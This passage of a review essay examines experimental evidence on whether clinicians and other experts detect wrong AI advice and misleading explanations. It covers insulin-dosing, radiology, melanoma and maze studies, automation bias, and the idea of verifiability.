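The best way to test whether people react to a wrong explanation is to keep the advice the same and change the reasons. He, Ying and colleagues (2026) did this on a small scale in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*. Their system recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes and lists the ten factors that most raised or lowered the dose, such as yesterday's blood sugar or the patient's weight.

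Eight clinicians first used the system with its normal explanations. Four were juniors with one to three years of experience, and four were "seniors" with roughly four to seven. Across 40 cases, their doses differed from those set by a panel of three specialists by an average of 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the recommended dose, and 0.89 with the dose and explanation. Adding the explanation did not significantly reduce the error further, and most of the overall gain came from the juniors. Confidence rose more clearly, from 7.18 out of 10 without AI to 7.79 with the dose and 8.49 with the dose and explanation.

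He and colleagues then shuffled the explanations for ten cases by randomly re-pairing factors with effects on the dose, so that a high blood sugar reading might appear as a reason to give less insulin. Experts checked that none of the shuffled explanations made medical sense. The clinicians did not know about the change. The benefits of the AI's help shrank and in some cases reversed. Junior clinicians were particularly likely to do worse.

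This is useful evidence that the content of an explanation matters, because a shuffled list should have worked just as well if people were only reassured by seeing a list. But we can't tell whether the clinicians noticed that the reasons were wrong, because the "benefit" score combines the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence. A junior clinician would score worse either by believing the false reasons and changing a good dose, or by seeing that they were absurd and becoming less sure of a correct dose.

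The difference between juniors and seniors is only suggestive, because each group had four clinicians and there were ten cases. The seniors also had much less experience than the radiologists in the language model experiment. The seniors may have done better with shuffled explanations because they recognised that these were wrong, or because they already relied less on the system.

The same ambiguity affects an experiment outside medicine. In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) gave 22 master's students in artificial intelligence 19 logic puzzles with answers from a simulated ChatGPT. The AI answered 13 puzzles correctly but gave misleading explanations for six of those. In one of these six, it correctly picked "flowers" as the odd one out but explained that the other words were colours, when they were names of flowers.

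Students were significantly less accurate when the AI gave a right answer with a misleading explanation. Cabitza and colleagues call this the "XAI halo effect", in which a bad explanation makes right advice look bad too, so people reject it. The students were not significantly less confident in these cases (p = .086), which Cabitza and colleagues take as a sign that the students didn't realise the explanations were misleading.

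These two interpretations are hard to reconcile, because a student who rejects good advice over bad-looking reasons has noticed something about the reasons, while one who noticed nothing should have accepted the advice and got the puzzle right. Perhaps some students followed the false reasoning to a different answer, which would explain both the errors and the confidence. Harder puzzles may also have contributed, since the misleading and good explanations came with different puzzles.

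Misleading explanations hurt low scorers more than high scorers (p = .04). But the study had only 22 students, so the top and bottom quarters contained about five or six people each. The researchers also formed these groups from the students' accuracy in the same experiment, so the comparison may partly reflect who happened to do badly on the puzzles with misleading explanations.

### Where doctors look when the advice is unsafe

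Eye tracking shows more directly what doctors look at. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) observed 19 intensive care doctors in a simulation suite. Each doctor examined a mannequin, read its chart and monitor, and prescribed fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed doses supposedly recommended by an AI, some of them unsafe, along with four kinds of explanation, and the doctor could change the prescription.

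The doctors' eyes came to rest on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe (p = .002). Almost all of the increase was in looks at the recommendation itself. The average count for an explanation was 94 with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. This difference was not clear, but Nagendran and colleagues warn that they had too few participants to detect one, so the doctors may well have looked at the explanations somewhat more when the advice was unsafe.

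The doctors seem to have spotted bad advice by comparing the recommended dose with what they knew about the patient. This is a sensible method, but it gives them little reason to examine the explanation. If the dose looked reasonable, an explanation could be wrong in every detail and go unnoticed. Doctors rated the explanations as useful (3.2 out of 4 on average), but their ratings of the different types were unrelated to how much they looked at each one.

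*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a similar simulation that may have included some of the same participants. Doctors stopped unsafe recommendations more often than safe ones, but not always, and they again paid no more visual attention to the explanations when the recommendation was unsafe. Junior doctors were more likely than seniors to refer the decision to someone else. A junior who can't tell whether advice is wrong may still know enough to ask for help, which accuracy scores usually don't measure. However, human colleagues could persuade a minority of doctors to follow an unsafe recommendation.

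### Why saliency maps can still raise accuracy

Saliency maps did little to protect clinicians from the biased models, but they worked much better in another experiment. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked 113 US radiologists to look for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. All of them saw an AI's score, and some also saw a saliency map.

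The maps raised balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, a gain of 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). Balanced accuracy averages the share of X-rays with lesions that a radiologist identifies and the share of clear X-rays that she correctly passes. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. The share of clear X-rays that radiologists passed must have risen from about 68% to 77%.

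Senoner and colleagues expected maps to help radiologists follow the AI when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong, but the maps helped with only one of these.

| | Score only | Score and saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The maps made radiologists more willing to accept the AI's assessment, right or wrong. In the terms of signal detection theory, d′ rises only slightly, from about 0.8 to 0.9, while c falls from about −0.2 to −0.45, a clear shift towards acceptance. (These values cover every X-ray, not just disagreements, so they aren't comparable with those for studies that recorded a first answer.)

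Accepting the AI's assessments more often helped because the AI was nearly always right. Its published accuracy figures imply five errors on the 50 X-rays (two missed lesions and three false alarms). The maps led each radiologist to accept about 4.4 more of the 45 correct assessments and to overrule about 0.3 fewer of the five errors. If the AI had been right only half the time and the radiologists had accepted and overruled its assessments at the same rates, the net gain would have shrunk from about four X-rays in 50 to less than one.

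This resolves much of the apparent conflict with the biased-model trial, because average accuracy can rise while people become no better, or even slightly worse, at catching the AI's mistakes. Jabbour and colleagues tested mistakes separately and made them common, so the weakness was visible. In the radiologists' experiment, mistakes were rare enough that gains on other cases hid it. However, the finding about overruling rests on only five X-rays, and it shows at most that the maps didn't help with those.

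The mixture of good and bad maps may matter too. Senoner and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which explanations added only 1.5 points, and suggest that biased explanations had reduced participants' trust. The description fits the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, where the gain from the ordinary model was 2.9 points without maps and 4.4 points with them. If the suggestion is right, clinicians noticed that some maps were poor but responded by trusting all of them less.

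Saliency maps can help people catch errors in other settings. Senoner and colleagues also ran their experiment with 48 workers at a Siemens electronics factory, who checked images of circuit boards for defects. Workers with maps overruled 96.9% of the AI's wrong assessments, compared with 86.4% for those without. When a map points to a supposedly missing component, the worker can easily see whether the component is there. A radiologist who follows a map to a faint shadow on a lung still has to decide what the shadow is.

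### Few studies test this directly

Most research on medical explanations is too weak to settle these questions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI image analysis. It rated 31 at high risk of bias, 13 at moderate risk and 8 at low risk. (These add up to 52, so the review seems to have counted one study twice.) Of the 51 studies, 33 had ten or fewer clinicians, and the review automatically rated any study with fewer than ten as high risk.

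Studies mostly measure what clinicians think of explanations. Of the 33 that directly measured trust, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six directly tested whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong advice. Two found that they did, and both used explanations designed to make clinicians question the AI. Two others found that explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice, one found no effect, and one had mixed results.

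The more reliable studies in the review are less encouraging. In one, an AI's predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding saliency maps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement, and 31% of the changes the explanations prompted were wrong. In another, 28 clinicians became less accurate at diagnosing breast cancer as the explanations became more detailed. Ud Din and colleagues also describe an experiment with 92 radiologists in which saliency maps did not reduce over-reliance. They excluded it from their main analysis because people, not an AI, had designed the explanations.

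Clinicians' own reports are a poor substitute for testing whether they notice wrong explanations. When 27 ophthalmologists rated how well they understood six kinds of AI output, they often overestimated their understanding. A doctor who misunderstands an explanation without realizing it is unlikely to report that it was wrong.

The review covers only medical images, and its largest study had 118 participants, so it can't include the larger trial by Jabbour and colleagues. But *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a broader review, also finds no simple benefit from explanations. Among the four factors that researchers had commonly studied, clinicians' existing attitudes to AI and the correctness of its advice had more consistent effects than clinicians' expertise and whether the AI gave an explanation.

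Even the six safety studies in the review by Ud Din and colleagues concern wrong advice rather than wrong explanations, and the review's classification has no category for whether clinicians can recognise a wrong explanation. Experiments that varied explanation quality also provide very little evidence about which doctors are better at spotting bad explanations. To measure this, researchers would need to ask doctors to flag false reasons and recruit enough specialists and non-specialists to compare the two groups.

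## When does expertise fail to help, or make matters worse?

Skilled people can lose the benefit of their knowledge when they work with AI. They may give good advice too little weight, or stop doubting their own mistake because the AI made the same one. They may also misapply what they know to an unfamiliar case, or be less skilled than they think. Most of the evidence concerns wrong advice, though some also bears on explanations.

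### Experts who discount good advice

*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 online workers. Everyone guessed a man's weight from a photograph and forecast three events: whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, whether a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack that year, and whether the UK would formally begin to leave the EU before July 2017. They then all received the same advice and could revise their answers. The researchers told some people that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from people.

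The main measure was the weight on advice, which is how far a person moves from their first answer towards the advice, as a fraction of the distance between the two. Someone who starts at 40%, sees advice of 20% and moves to 35% has covered a quarter of the distance, a weight of 0.25. The professionals gave advice much less weight than the online workers did. The online workers moved further when they thought the advice came from an algorithm. The professionals heavily discounted advice whether or not they thought it came from an algorithm, so they don't seem to have disliked algorithms in particular.

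This made the professionals' forecasts less accurate. They were worse than the online workers' forecasts when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm, but about as good when it was labeled as coming from a person.

A person who knows more than her adviser should give the advice less weight, so discounting is not always a mistake. Here the advice came from a forecasting tournament in which many people competed to be accurate, so ignoring it is harder to justify. But the accuracy result rests on only three forecasts, and one piece of advice was poor, giving a 12% chance to the cyber sanctions that happened on 29 December. The professionals were also older than the online workers and almost all men, so the groups differed in more than forecasting experience.

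Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence that experts use AI badly in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability that chest X-rays showed certain abnormalities, with and without seeing an AI's estimates. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not improve their average performance. The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists, because many of these conditions have no definitive test.

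To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who combines evidence correctly. Their model uses odds, where a probability of 20% is odds of 0.25:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(own odds)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the AI's output is when the abnormality is present than when it is absent. Someone who weighs the AI's output and their own reading correctly gives each a weight of 1. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own reading.

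Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of an abnormality, and the AI's output is ten times as likely with an abnormality as without one. If the AI's evidence is independent of hers, she should raise her estimate to about 71%. With the weights from the experiment, she would raise it only to about 35%, and might send the patient home.

But underweighting can't explain the whole result. Agarwal and colleagues show that a person who gives the AI too little weight, and makes no other mistake, still does better with the AI than without it. In the experiment, AI help improved performance when the AI was confident an abnormality was absent, but reduced it when the AI was unsure.

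The best-fitting explanation is that radiologists also counted the same evidence twice, since the AI's prediction was based on the same image they were reading. If a faint shadow raises both the radiologist's estimate and the AI's, the AI's prediction adds little to what she already knows, but she may treat it as a separate reason for suspicion. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, whereas someone who allowed for the overlap would have lowered them.

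The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues shows that experts can use advice poorly. Because it included no novices for comparison, it doesn't show, as the forecasting study did, that experts use advice worse than other people. Agarwal and colleagues cite a later analysis in which neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which radiologists gained from the AI.

### When the AI makes the same mistake

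A doctor who wrongly diagnoses a harmless mole as melanoma may reconsider if the AI disagrees, but she has less reason to look again if it makes the same mistake. Rikard Rosenbacke and colleagues call this false confirmation.

The usual measures of reliance, RAIR and RSR, count only cases where the person and the AI disagree. A doctor could therefore score perfectly on both and still keep every mistake that the AI shares.

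False confirmation matters for proposals to use AI as a second opinion. *AI and XAI second opinion* (2024) describes a dispute between ethicists over whether an AI can replace a second doctor. Kempt and Nagel would consult another person only when the AI's conclusion differs substantially from the first doctor's. Jongsma and Sand would want a second human opinion even when the two conclusions match. The first policy saves time, but nobody else would review cases where the doctor and the AI make the same error.

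In *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration* (Rosenbacke, 2025), eleven physicians diagnosed recurrent ear infections in children, first alone, then with an AI's advice, and then with the advice and an explanation. They described their reasoning aloud. False confirmation, in which the AI agreed with a physician's mistake, accounted for more than two-thirds of all their errors. In these cases the physicians seemed to trust the AI blindly, with or without an explanation. However, the study was small, and the share of errors depends on how often the physicians and this particular AI made the same mistake.

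In a melanoma experiment by Chanda and colleagues, separate from their language model study, clinicians classified skin lesions as melanomas or ordinary moles, and at least two weeks later saw the same lesions with an AI's diagnosis and explanation. *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors* (Wies, Hauser and Brinker, 2024) gives counts for all 109 clinicians, for the 15 who had been more accurate than the AI when working without it, and for the 20 lowest scorers. The fractions below are calculated from those counts.

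| | All clinicians | Best 15 | Lowest 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers without AI | 509 of 1,508 | 26 of 205 | 145 of 272 |
| Wrong answers with AI | 413 of 1,508 | 38 of 205 | 99 of 272 |
| Switched to the right answer when the AI was right (RAIR) | 199 of 359 (0.55) | 7 of 13 (0.54) | 52 of 104 (0.50) |
| Kept the right answer when the AI was wrong (RSR) | 82 of 146 (0.56) | 14 of 26 (0.54) | 18 of 24 (0.75) |
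| Kept a wrong answer that the AI shared | 131 of 150 (87%) | 12 of 13 (92%) | 37 of 41 (90%) |

Clinicians kept 87% of their wrong answers when the AI gave the same answer, compared with 45% when it contradicted them. The best clinicians were no better than the rest at correcting mistakes that the AI also made. These false confirmations, where the AI agreed with a wrong answer, accounted for 131 of the 413 errors (32%) that remained with AI assistance. They don't affect relative AI reliance (RAIR) or relative self-reliance (RSR).

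The gap between 87% and 45% doesn't measure the harm done by the AI's agreement, though. In the 45% group, the AI offered the right answer, which would help clinicians correct themselves. The lesions that fooled both clinician and AI were also probably harder. Researchers could isolate the effect of agreement by having some clinicians reread the same lesions without AI. If those clinicians also repeated 87% of their mistakes, the AI's agreement would have done no harm beyond failing to help.

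The clinicians and the AI tended to fail on the same lesions. Wies and colleagues describe their correctness as independent because the clinicians answered before seeing the AI's advice. But both were wrong on 150 readings, compared with the roughly 100 expected if their errors had been unrelated.

The overlap was especially large among the best clinicians. The AI repeated half of their 26 initial mistakes, compared with 28% of the lowest scorers' mistakes. This may be because skilled people get the easy cases right, so their remaining errors are on lesions that are difficult for anyone, including the AI. The best group made few mistakes, so the evidence is limited, but it suggests that an AI may be a less useful check on an expert than its average accuracy implies.

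The best clinicians also made more errors with AI than without it (38 compared with 26). Wies and colleagues treat this as confirmation of Rosenbacke's claim that AI makes the best clinicians less accurate. But the researchers chose this group by its accuracy on the first reading, when each person saw only about 14 lesions. Some members probably scored well by luck and would have done worse the second time even without AI. Eight of the group's 20 new errors came on lesions where the AI had agreed with their right answer, so its diagnosis can't have misled them. Wies and colleagues suggest that unrealistic explanations might cause people to abandon a right answer, but ordinary inconsistency between two readings could also explain these errors.

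#### An attempt to measure the effect of agreement

In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) tried to measure false confirmation in a task with numerical answers. Twenty-eight pathology experts, over half with more than 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later they repeated the task, this time seeing a real AI's estimate and examples of the cells it had counted as tumour and as normal tissue.

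The researchers took the cases where the expert's first and final estimates were both wrong by more than five percentage points and calculated how strongly the final estimate depended on each source.

| | Weight on the AI's estimate | Weight on own first estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI close to the expert's estimate, and wrong in the same direction | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| AI more than 15 points from the expert's estimate | 0.43 | 0.47 |

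Experts gave the AI more weight when it supported their own mistake, and reported more confidence in those cases. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the AI contributed to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

The way cases were selected weakens this conclusion. An expert who looked again and reached an accurate estimate was excluded from the analysis, whether or not the AI had agreed with her. In the first row, the final estimate also had to err in the same direction as the AI's. These rules remove many people who resisted the AI's mistake, so they could make its influence look stronger. When two numbers are close together, it is also hard to tell which one a person followed. The experiment shows that experts don't treat all advice alike, but it doesn't establish how many errors the AI's agreement prevented them from correcting.

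Explanations may have a similar effect on people who have already made up their minds. Rosbach and colleagues describe a study by Wysocki and colleagues in which participants decided whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 to hospital. Participants used the AI's explanations to justify their initial decisions, but did not change their minds when the explanations contradicted them. An expert who reads this way could notice flaws in an explanation she disagrees with and miss the same flaws in one she agrees with. Explanations can also mislead people who start out right, as with the birders who gave up correct answers when three matching pictures supported the AI's wrong one.

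### Using expertise outside its range

Specialists sometimes have to judge cases from a neighbouring field. A cardiologist might mistake a breathless patient's lung problem for heart failure. If an AI suggests heart failure and explains it in terms she uses every day, the explanation may sound right to her. A doctor with no specialty might feel less sure and investigate further.

Mars (2026), in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, proposes a theory of "transitive expert error", which happens when someone applies sound reasoning from one field to another that looks similar but works differently. The theory predicts that experts will do worse in these cases than people with no relevant training.

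Mars gives two main reasons. Experts recognise familiar words and patterns but overlook differences in what causes them, and they stay confident, partly because other people still treat them as authorities. A novice who finds a problem strange may slow down, but the same problem feels familiar to an expert, so she has no cue to do so. Thinking harder may not help if she is still using the wrong model of the problem. Mars expects the error to be worse when two fields share vocabulary, when people want an immediate answer, and when feedback comes late.

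In this theory, unlike in ordinary overconfidence, the expertise is real. A cardiologist could judge her own ability accurately within cardiology and misjudge it only when a lung case resembles a heart case.

Mars presents no new data, and the studies he cites give his argument limited support. One is Philip Tetlock's 20-year study of political and economic forecasting, in which experts did only slightly better than chance. These events are hard for anyone to predict, and the result does not show that experts do worse than novices. Mars also cites evidence that surgeons and internists recommend different treatments for identical patients. This suggests that training shapes a doctor's preferences, but not that a surgeon would do worse than someone without medical training.

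Experiments on "negative transfer", in which learning one task makes people worse at another, are closer to the theory. Mars cites a classic study in which people trained on one problem did worse on a second than people with no training. As he describes it, though, the two problems looked different but had a similar structure. His theory concerns the opposite case, in which problems look similar but have different structures.

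The medical experiments fit a weaker claim, that expertise doesn't help outside the expert's field. In the small study of rare blood diseases, for example, extra years of practice in other fields neither clearly helped nor clearly hindered doctors.

A direct test would give specialists and less specialised doctors the same cases from a neighbouring field, with a mix of right and wrong AI explanations. Some of the cases would only superficially resemble the specialists' usual work. The results would support Mars's theory if the specialists accepted more wrong explanations than the other doctors did on these misleading cases, but not on the rest.

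### Overrating one's own ability

People also reject good advice because they overestimate their own ability. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) found that people who overestimated their performance tended to rely on AI too little. The paper links this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the idea that people with little skill are especially likely to overrate themselves.

People who overestimate their own accuracy may reject correct answers from an AI. They can look like stubborn experts even though they may have little expertise. Suppose a person believes she answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and knows that the AI gets 70% right. Given that belief, it makes sense for her to keep her own answer whenever they disagree. But if she actually gets only 50% right, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, the AI will be right in 70% of those disagreements.

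Part of the Dunning-Kruger effect may be a statistical illusion, an objection that Mars also raises. A test score reflects luck as well as skill. Someone who is unlucky will score below her true ability, so a reasonable estimate of that ability will look too high. Low scorers will therefore seem overconfident as a group even if nobody has a distorted view of themselves. This makes it risky to sort people by the gap between their estimate and their score on a single short test.

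Self-knowledge may still matter despite the objection. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Martin in which radiologists with more accurate beliefs about their own accuracy gained more from AI. How much a radiologist benefits from AI may therefore depend more on knowing how good she is than on being good.

Another experiment by Logg and colleagues also shows how people favour their own judgment. They asked 403 people whether to stake a bonus on an algorithm's estimate or a person's. When the alternative was a stranger's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, but a smaller majority, 66%, did so when the alternative was their own. They chose before seeing the information for the task, so those who backed themselves had no estimate yet to defend.

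People who overrate their own expertise can distort research that relies on self-ratings. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study by Bashkirova and Krpan in which psychologists who reported more expertise were more sceptical of AI suggestions that conflicted with their own opinions. Those psychologists may have known more or only thought they did. The same doubt applies to the data analysis study by Ma and colleagues, who also used participants' own ratings to identify experts.

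### Better judgment or greater stubbornness?

An expert who keeps her correct answer after the AI gives wrong advice may have recognised the mistake, or she may rarely change her mind. To separate sensitivity to errors from a bias against changing answers, researchers need to record people's answers before they see the advice and include enough cases of both right and wrong advice.

The forecasting experiment recorded first answers, but each question came with only one piece of advice, and there were too few questions to compare good advice with bad. The professionals changed their answers less after seeing advice, and this didn't make them more accurate. The tumour cell experiment included accurate and inaccurate AI estimates, but its main analysis left out the cases where experts ended up close to the truth. A finding that people rely too little on AI, like the one by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju,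 also needs to be compared with how the same people respond to wrong advice.

In the melanoma data, the best clinicians were no better than the lowest scorers at telling right advice from wrong, and no more stubborn. Their RAIR and RSR add up to 1.08, compared with 1.25 for the lowest scorers, and a sum of 1 would mean no such ability. They gave up right answers for wrong advice in 12 of 26 cases, compared with 6 of 24 among the lowest scorers. These differences could easily be chance, because the best group disagreed with the AI only 39 times, but they don't support the idea that people who are good at diagnosis are also good at judging an AI's diagnoses.

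The radiology experiment separates the two differently, by comparing each radiologist's estimates with and without AI against the best use of both sources. The radiologists were stubborn, giving the AI about a quarter of the weight it deserved. They were also poor at recognising when its prediction added new information. Persuading them to trust the AI more would address only the first problem and could make the second worse, because they would give more weight to evidence they had already counted.

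## Do harder tasks make wrong explanations harder to catch?

When the AI was wrong, specialists did better than other doctors at reading chest X-rays, but not at predicting how lung cancer patients would respond to treatment. Perhaps the second task is harder, and expertise stops helping once a task is hard enough. To test this idea, we need to define "harder", which researchers use to mean at least three different things.

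### Complexity, difficulty and the cost of checking

Task complexity is how many pieces of information a task involves and how they depend on one another. Researchers mostly take the idea from Campbell (1988) and Wood (1986), who treat it as a property of the task that doesn't depend on who is doing it. Wood divides it into the number of distinct pieces of information, the number of steps, and how much either changes during the task.

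*A Missing Piece in the Puzzle* (Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju, 2023) applies Wood's scheme to a typical experiment in which people predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Participants see the AI's prediction and seven facts about the defendant, which makes eight pieces of information. They take three steps: make a first decision, look at the prediction, and decide again. Nothing changes while they work, so the third part of the scheme is zero. Salimzadeh and colleagues also count an explanation as extra information, because people have to read and understand it. By this measure, an explanation always makes a task more complex, even when it helps.

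A task's difficulty is how often people fail at it, so unlike complexity, it depends on who is trying. An X-ray contains the same information for a resident and a radiologist, but the resident will misread it more often.

Checking an AI output independently can take little time and effort even when the problem is hard. Most people would need a while to work out whether 8,051 is a prime number. If an AI says it isn't because 83 × 97 = 8,051, they can check the multiplication in a minute. The same check would expose a wrong explanation, such as 83 × 98 = 8,051.

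A task can also be easy to do but hard to check. The prediction about the defendant involves only eight pieces of information, and anyone can make it in seconds. But nobody can check it that day, because whether it is right depends on what the defendant does over the next two years.

### Bias where checking is complicated

Researchers used to associate automation bias with multitasking, such as when a pilot has to watch several instruments at once and so tends to trust the autopilot. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed the evidence and found the bias in single tasks too. These tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and the machine's output was complicated to check. Lyell and Coiera conclude that the bias is associated with the mental load of a decision, whether or not the person is multitasking.

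Lyell and Coiera acknowledge that the studies they reviewed reported automation bias in very different ways, and that few gave the statistical significance of the bias compared with a control condition. Tasks that are complicated to check also tend to differ from other tasks in many ways, so a pattern across studies can't establish that the effort of checking causes the bias. Establishing that requires an experiment that changes the effort of checking and keeps the rest of the task the same.

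### Wrong paths through a maze

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this with mazes. Across five studies, 731 online workers had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path always went through a wall.

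A path that goes through a wall is a wrong explanation, and people can spot it without special knowledge. Rejecting a wrong answer in this experiment is therefore close to catching a wrong explanation, although some participants may have ignored the path and solved the maze themselves. The AI never gave a right answer with a wrong path, so the experiment had no case like the Cerulean Warbler with the grey head.

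The mazes were 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares. When no path was drawn, people accepted more wrong answers on medium mazes than on small ones. Drawing the path made no clear difference on small or medium mazes, but it clearly reduced how often people accepted wrong answers on large ones. If the estimates are log-odds, as they appear to be, the odds of accepting a wrong answer on a large maze were nearly six times as high without the path as with it.

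Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this by how people weigh effort against benefits. A person can solve the maze alone, check the AI's answer, or accept it unchecked. Following the AI's path to check it takes about as much effort as finding the exit alone on a small maze, but on a large maze it is much quicker than searching for a route, so checking becomes worthwhile.

Seeing the AI's path made up for only some of the added difficulty of bigger mazes. The published estimates imply that people who saw the path still accepted far more wrong answers on medium mazes than on small ones. The researchers had picked small mazes that everyone in a pilot test solved unaided, so participants hardly needed the path to see that the AI was wrong. On bigger mazes, they had to follow a longer line and notice the one place where it crossed a wall.

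The second study changed the difficulty of checking more directly. A new group read the path as a list of directions ("left, up, right") instead of seeing it on the maze. On medium and large mazes, these people accepted more wrong answers than those who saw the drawn path, and in an exploratory analysis they did no better than people who had no explanation. The directions contained the same information, but readers had to trace each step themselves. This extra work may also partly explain why doctors in the study by Kayser and colleagues reacted more to poor saliency maps than to poor sentences. The maze comparison is imperfect because the researchers recruited the group with written directions separately instead of randomly assigning people to the two formats.

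In a third, exploratory study, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. In a fourth, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents per correct maze than when they earned one cent, which suggests that over-reliance depends partly on how much effort people choose to make. People in a fifth study were willing to give up more money for an explanation when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to follow.

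### What makes an answer checkable

The maze results fit a broader argument in *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. Most explanations instead describe how the AI reached the answer, for instance by highlighting the words that influenced it. Fok and Weld think this may help engineers debug a model but seldom helps a user judge whether a particular answer is right.

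Highlighted text is sometimes enough to check an AI's answer, but not always. If an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence saying so in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can verify the answer from that sentence alone. If the AI says that a film review is positive and highlights "the special effects wowed me", the reader still has to read the rest, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

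Fok and Weld tabulate 29 tasks from earlier experiments. They judge that the explanations let people check the AI's answer in only five of them. In all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. This also happened in three of the other 24 tasks, but it happened there even when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanations were not clearly the cause.

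A perfect split is impressive, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed checking, when the results of the experiments were already known. It isn't obvious, for example, why a written rationale should make a trivia answer checkable but not an answer about a long document. The table would be stronger evidence if people who didn't know the results had classified the explanations.

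A person can catch a wrong explanation without learning whether the advice is wrong. A valid path proves that a maze has a way out, but a path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that there is none. Similarly, showing that 83 × 98 is not 8,051 doesn't prove that 8,051 is prime. If the advice is wrong, the person still has to find the right answer and has saved no time.

Expertise also matters after someone catches an error. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories and can always tell whether the AI is right. The AI is right only 10% of the time. Working alone, Avery is 80% accurate and Blake is 50% accurate. Both accept the AI's answer when it is right and otherwise classify the image themselves, so Avery scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% and Blake scores 55%. They catch errors equally well, so the difference comes entirely from how accurately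 they classify the images the AI gets wrong.

Knowledge also affects whether someone can check an explanation at all. Even checking a path through a maze requires knowing that it can't cross a wall. Fok and Weld borrow a condition from research on how groups solve problems: people who cannot solve a problem themselves must know enough to recognise a correct solution. This can take less knowledge than solving the problem. For example, someone who can't factor 8,051 can still check proposed factors by multiplying them. But when judging an explanation takes the same knowledge as finding the answer, a novice can't check any of it.

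### When people are unsure of the answer themselves

In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024), two hundred people read short biographies and chose the profession of the person described from five options: teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. They all saw an AI's answer, and about half also saw which words had most influenced it.

Zhang and colleagues wanted to vary difficulty without varying complexity. Every biography was a short text with the same five options, but some left more room for doubt than others. They scored each one by how much people disagreed about it without AI:

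difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

a is the share of people who chose the most popular answer. The score is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when people spread evenly over the five options, which makes a 0.2. Because the score measures disagreement, a biography that everyone gets wrong in the same way counts as easy.

The analysis covered 14 biographies that the AI had classified wrongly. People agreed with the wrong answers much more often as difficulty rose. On the easiest biographies, people who saw the highlighted words agreed less often than those who didn't, but this benefit shrank as difficulty increased (p = .039 for the interaction). The published odds ratios suggest that the benefit disappeared at a difficulty score of about 0.5, where about 60% of people choose the same answer. Above that score, the highlights may have slightly increased over-reliance.

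This looks like the opposite of the maze result, where explanations helped only on the hardest version. The difference is probably how easily people could use the explanation to check the AI's answer. A large maze takes a long time to solve, but someone who traces the path can see where it hits a wall without solving the maze. Highlighted words are harder to check because a word like "patients" might suggest a physician, a surgeon or a psychologist, and a reader must already have a good idea of the profession to see that the AI has put too much weight on that word.

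Subject knowledge should therefore matter more with explanations of the second kind. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and Yin that fits this. Explanations of how much each feature contributed to a prediction helped participants rely on the AI more appropriately in a task they knew more about, but not in one they knew less about.

Both results concern wrong advice. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) addresses misleading explanations more directly. It found that people's trust in them held up best on questions of medium or high difficulty.

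### Adding more information

If catching errors depends on checking, task complexity should make errors harder to catch when it makes checking take more effort, and should otherwise have little effect. The evidence on complexity itself is mixed, which is consistent with this.

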